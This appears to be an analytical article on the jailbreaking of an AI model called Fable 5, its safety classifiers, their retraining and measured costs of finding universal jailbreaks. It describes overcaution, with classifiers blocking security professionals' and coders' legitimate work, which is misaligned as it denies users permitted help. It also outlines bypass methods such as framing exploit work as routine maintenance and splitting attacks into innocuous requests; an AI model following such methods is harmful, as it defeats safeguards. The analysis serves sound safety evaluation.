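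At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Constitutional Classifiers++ had refused 0.05% of real traffic, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can include many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects. When the safeguards triggered, users got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, which makes each false positive less disruptive.

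The retrained classifier especially disrupted the work of security professionals. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains them, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. Defenders were therefore losing access to the strongest public model for the work Anthropic most wanted it to help with.

### How serious the bypass was

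Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their prompts broadly presented the work as routine software maintenance.

According to CNAS, US officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and take the model offline. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

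Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that the technique was narrow. It later gave the same tasks to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might unlock hard tasks as well as easy ones, so officials who learned of it within three days of the release had reason to worry. But Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence, and Anthropic reports that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards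 and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

On that evidence, withdrawing the model from everyone looks like an overreaction, though the government didn't have all of it on 12 June.

People also disagreed about whether Fable 5 had really been jailbroken. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) argued that the model's restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days. Amazon's technique was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, since it got the model to do something the safeguards should have blocked. When Anthropic called the reported jailbreaks "minor", it was referring to how much harm they made possible.

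Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, made a separate claim of a bypass and posted screenshots of answers about hacking and chemistry. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the evidence remains disputed. OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied the method had got past the separate classifiers. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed, because screenshots alone can't settle it. An alarming answer may have come from Opus 4.8 after the classifiers worked as intended, or it may concern something they were never meant to block.

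### What the retraining fixed

The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it or for unreported techniques. The 99% figure shows that a developer can quickly repair a known weakness, as Sangfor had also done. Sangfor's guardrail improved only slightly on attacks it hadn't yet been retrained to recognise, and nothing published shows that the new Fable 5 classifier did any better.

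The retrained classifier may hold up somewhat better against people who adapt, depending on how Anthropic changed it. Retraining can teach a classifier to recognise one wording of a request, which does little to stop other wordings. It can also make the classifier flag a whole type of work more readily, which should stop many variations but will block more harmless requests too. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which suggests that the retraining had at least some of this broader effect. Anthropic hasn't published the size of this increase, so we can't weigh it against the added protection.

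Anthropic hasn't disclosed the new classifier's training data either. There is no confirmation that it trained on synthetic variants of Amazon's attack, though that would have been an obvious choice because it had tested that kind of rapid retraining in 2025.

A persistent attacker could still get through occasionally, but Anthropic says the information they'd get isn't detailed enough to help with a cyberattack. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days to look for new attacks, so repeatedly using a known technique would carry considerable risk.

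Anthropic made the repair quickly, but it had an unusual advantage over companies that keep their models running during a repair. Fable 5 was offline from 12 June to 1 July, so attackers couldn't use the old weakness or study the new classifier while Anthropic worked.

### A scale for jailbreaks

After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores on four questions:

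- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

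Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's finding would probably score very low by this standard, since Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration.

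The scale makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is a poor measure of how well a classifier works. A jailbreak's score can fall because a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even if the defeated classifier hasn't changed. CNAS proposes similar questions, but also asks whether a jailbreak works only for single answers or for long tasks too. That distinction would have helped describe the UK institute's results on Fable 5.

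The scale also changed what Anthropic reports. In June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for that model or for Fable 5. The card describes a critical severity jailbreak as both universal and easy to obtain, so a universal jailbreak known only to a trusted tester might not qualify.

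Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for people to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. No results from it appear to be public.

### The rules changed too

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, released in July, had the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that it let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 also allows this, but it still blocks users from searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, which attackers are more likely to need to do. Most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do would therefore probably be allowed now.

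This changes the correct label for some requests, not the attacks. It makes later results harder to compare with earlier ones, because a developer can reduce both jailbreaks and false positives by permitting something it used to block. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did at launch, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the revised policy. The two models were about equally hard for Anthropic's automated attacker to beat. Anthropic therefore reduced this blocking without an obvious loss of protection, but better training may explain only part of the reduction.

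Anthropic changed the biology safeguards by a method closer to the original Constitutional Classifiers. At launch, Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, developed new training data from it and retrained the classifier. This reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and ambiguous requests, but reported no results from people trying to bypass the new version.

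Retraining the classifier may not stop people who split an attack into permitted requests. In outside tests of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had divided the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed, without revealing the target or the overall goal. In four of those ten, the testers got a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

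Anthropic doesn't consider these serious, and expects that weaker models could have done as well unaided. That may be right, but it is a prediction, not a test result. Attacks that split work across conversations and models are still hard to stop, because each request may be harmless by itself. A classifier that is given only one conversation can't detect what the user will do with the answer in another, just as the old output classifier had no access to the prompt. Looking for patterns across an account's stored traffic could help, but Anthropic can't see work done with another company's model.

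### The price of an attack in dollars and hours

*Redeploying Fable 5* says the classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". Two outside organisations have tried to measure such costs.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, built a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into parts and automatically recombines them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the non-profit reports sending several hundred thousand prompts to four models and estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute records how long its experts take to find one. The table combines FAR.AI's estimates with three of the institute's results.

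| Method | System | Cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Automated (FAR.AI) | Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for hacking alone |
| Automated (FAR.AI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Automated (FAR.AI) | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |
| Experts (UK institute) | Earlier of two leading systems, biology | 10 minutes |
| Experts (UK institute) | System released six months later, biology | Over 7 hours |
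| Experts (UK institute) | GPT-5.5 | Within 6 hours |

The biology results come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, and the GPT-5.5 result comes from CNAS. The 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required a new attack. By the time the report was published, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

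FAR.AI's results show that safeguards can make a very large difference, at least against automated attacks. The gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models was more than 200-fold. But the toolkit recombines techniques that people have invented, which is also roughly how developers generate synthetic training data. A classifier could do very well against the toolkit and still fail against someone with a new idea. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and calls its figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

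FAR.AI found nothing in Fable 5, so $14,000 is an estimated minimum cost for an attacker using its toolkit. The institute's experts succeeded, so the hours they spent are an upper bound on the time a very skilled team needs. A system could withstand $14,000 worth of automated attacks and still be bypassed by experts in a few hours, at much lower cost. That sum isn't much to a criminal group or a government, and Anthropic has offered up to $45,000 for attacks on its classifiers.

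The hours reported for expert attacks may include a lot of automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when one system refused to answer, the institute's team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The times also vary by subject. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The strength of a company's best classifier is therefore poor evidence of how well its model resists attacks on subjects the classifier doesn't cover.

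The institute's few hours on Fable 5 can't be compared with the times in the table. Its testers warned that the time they took did not measure how robust Fable 5 was relative to other models. They had a short period before the release, had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks, and were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.
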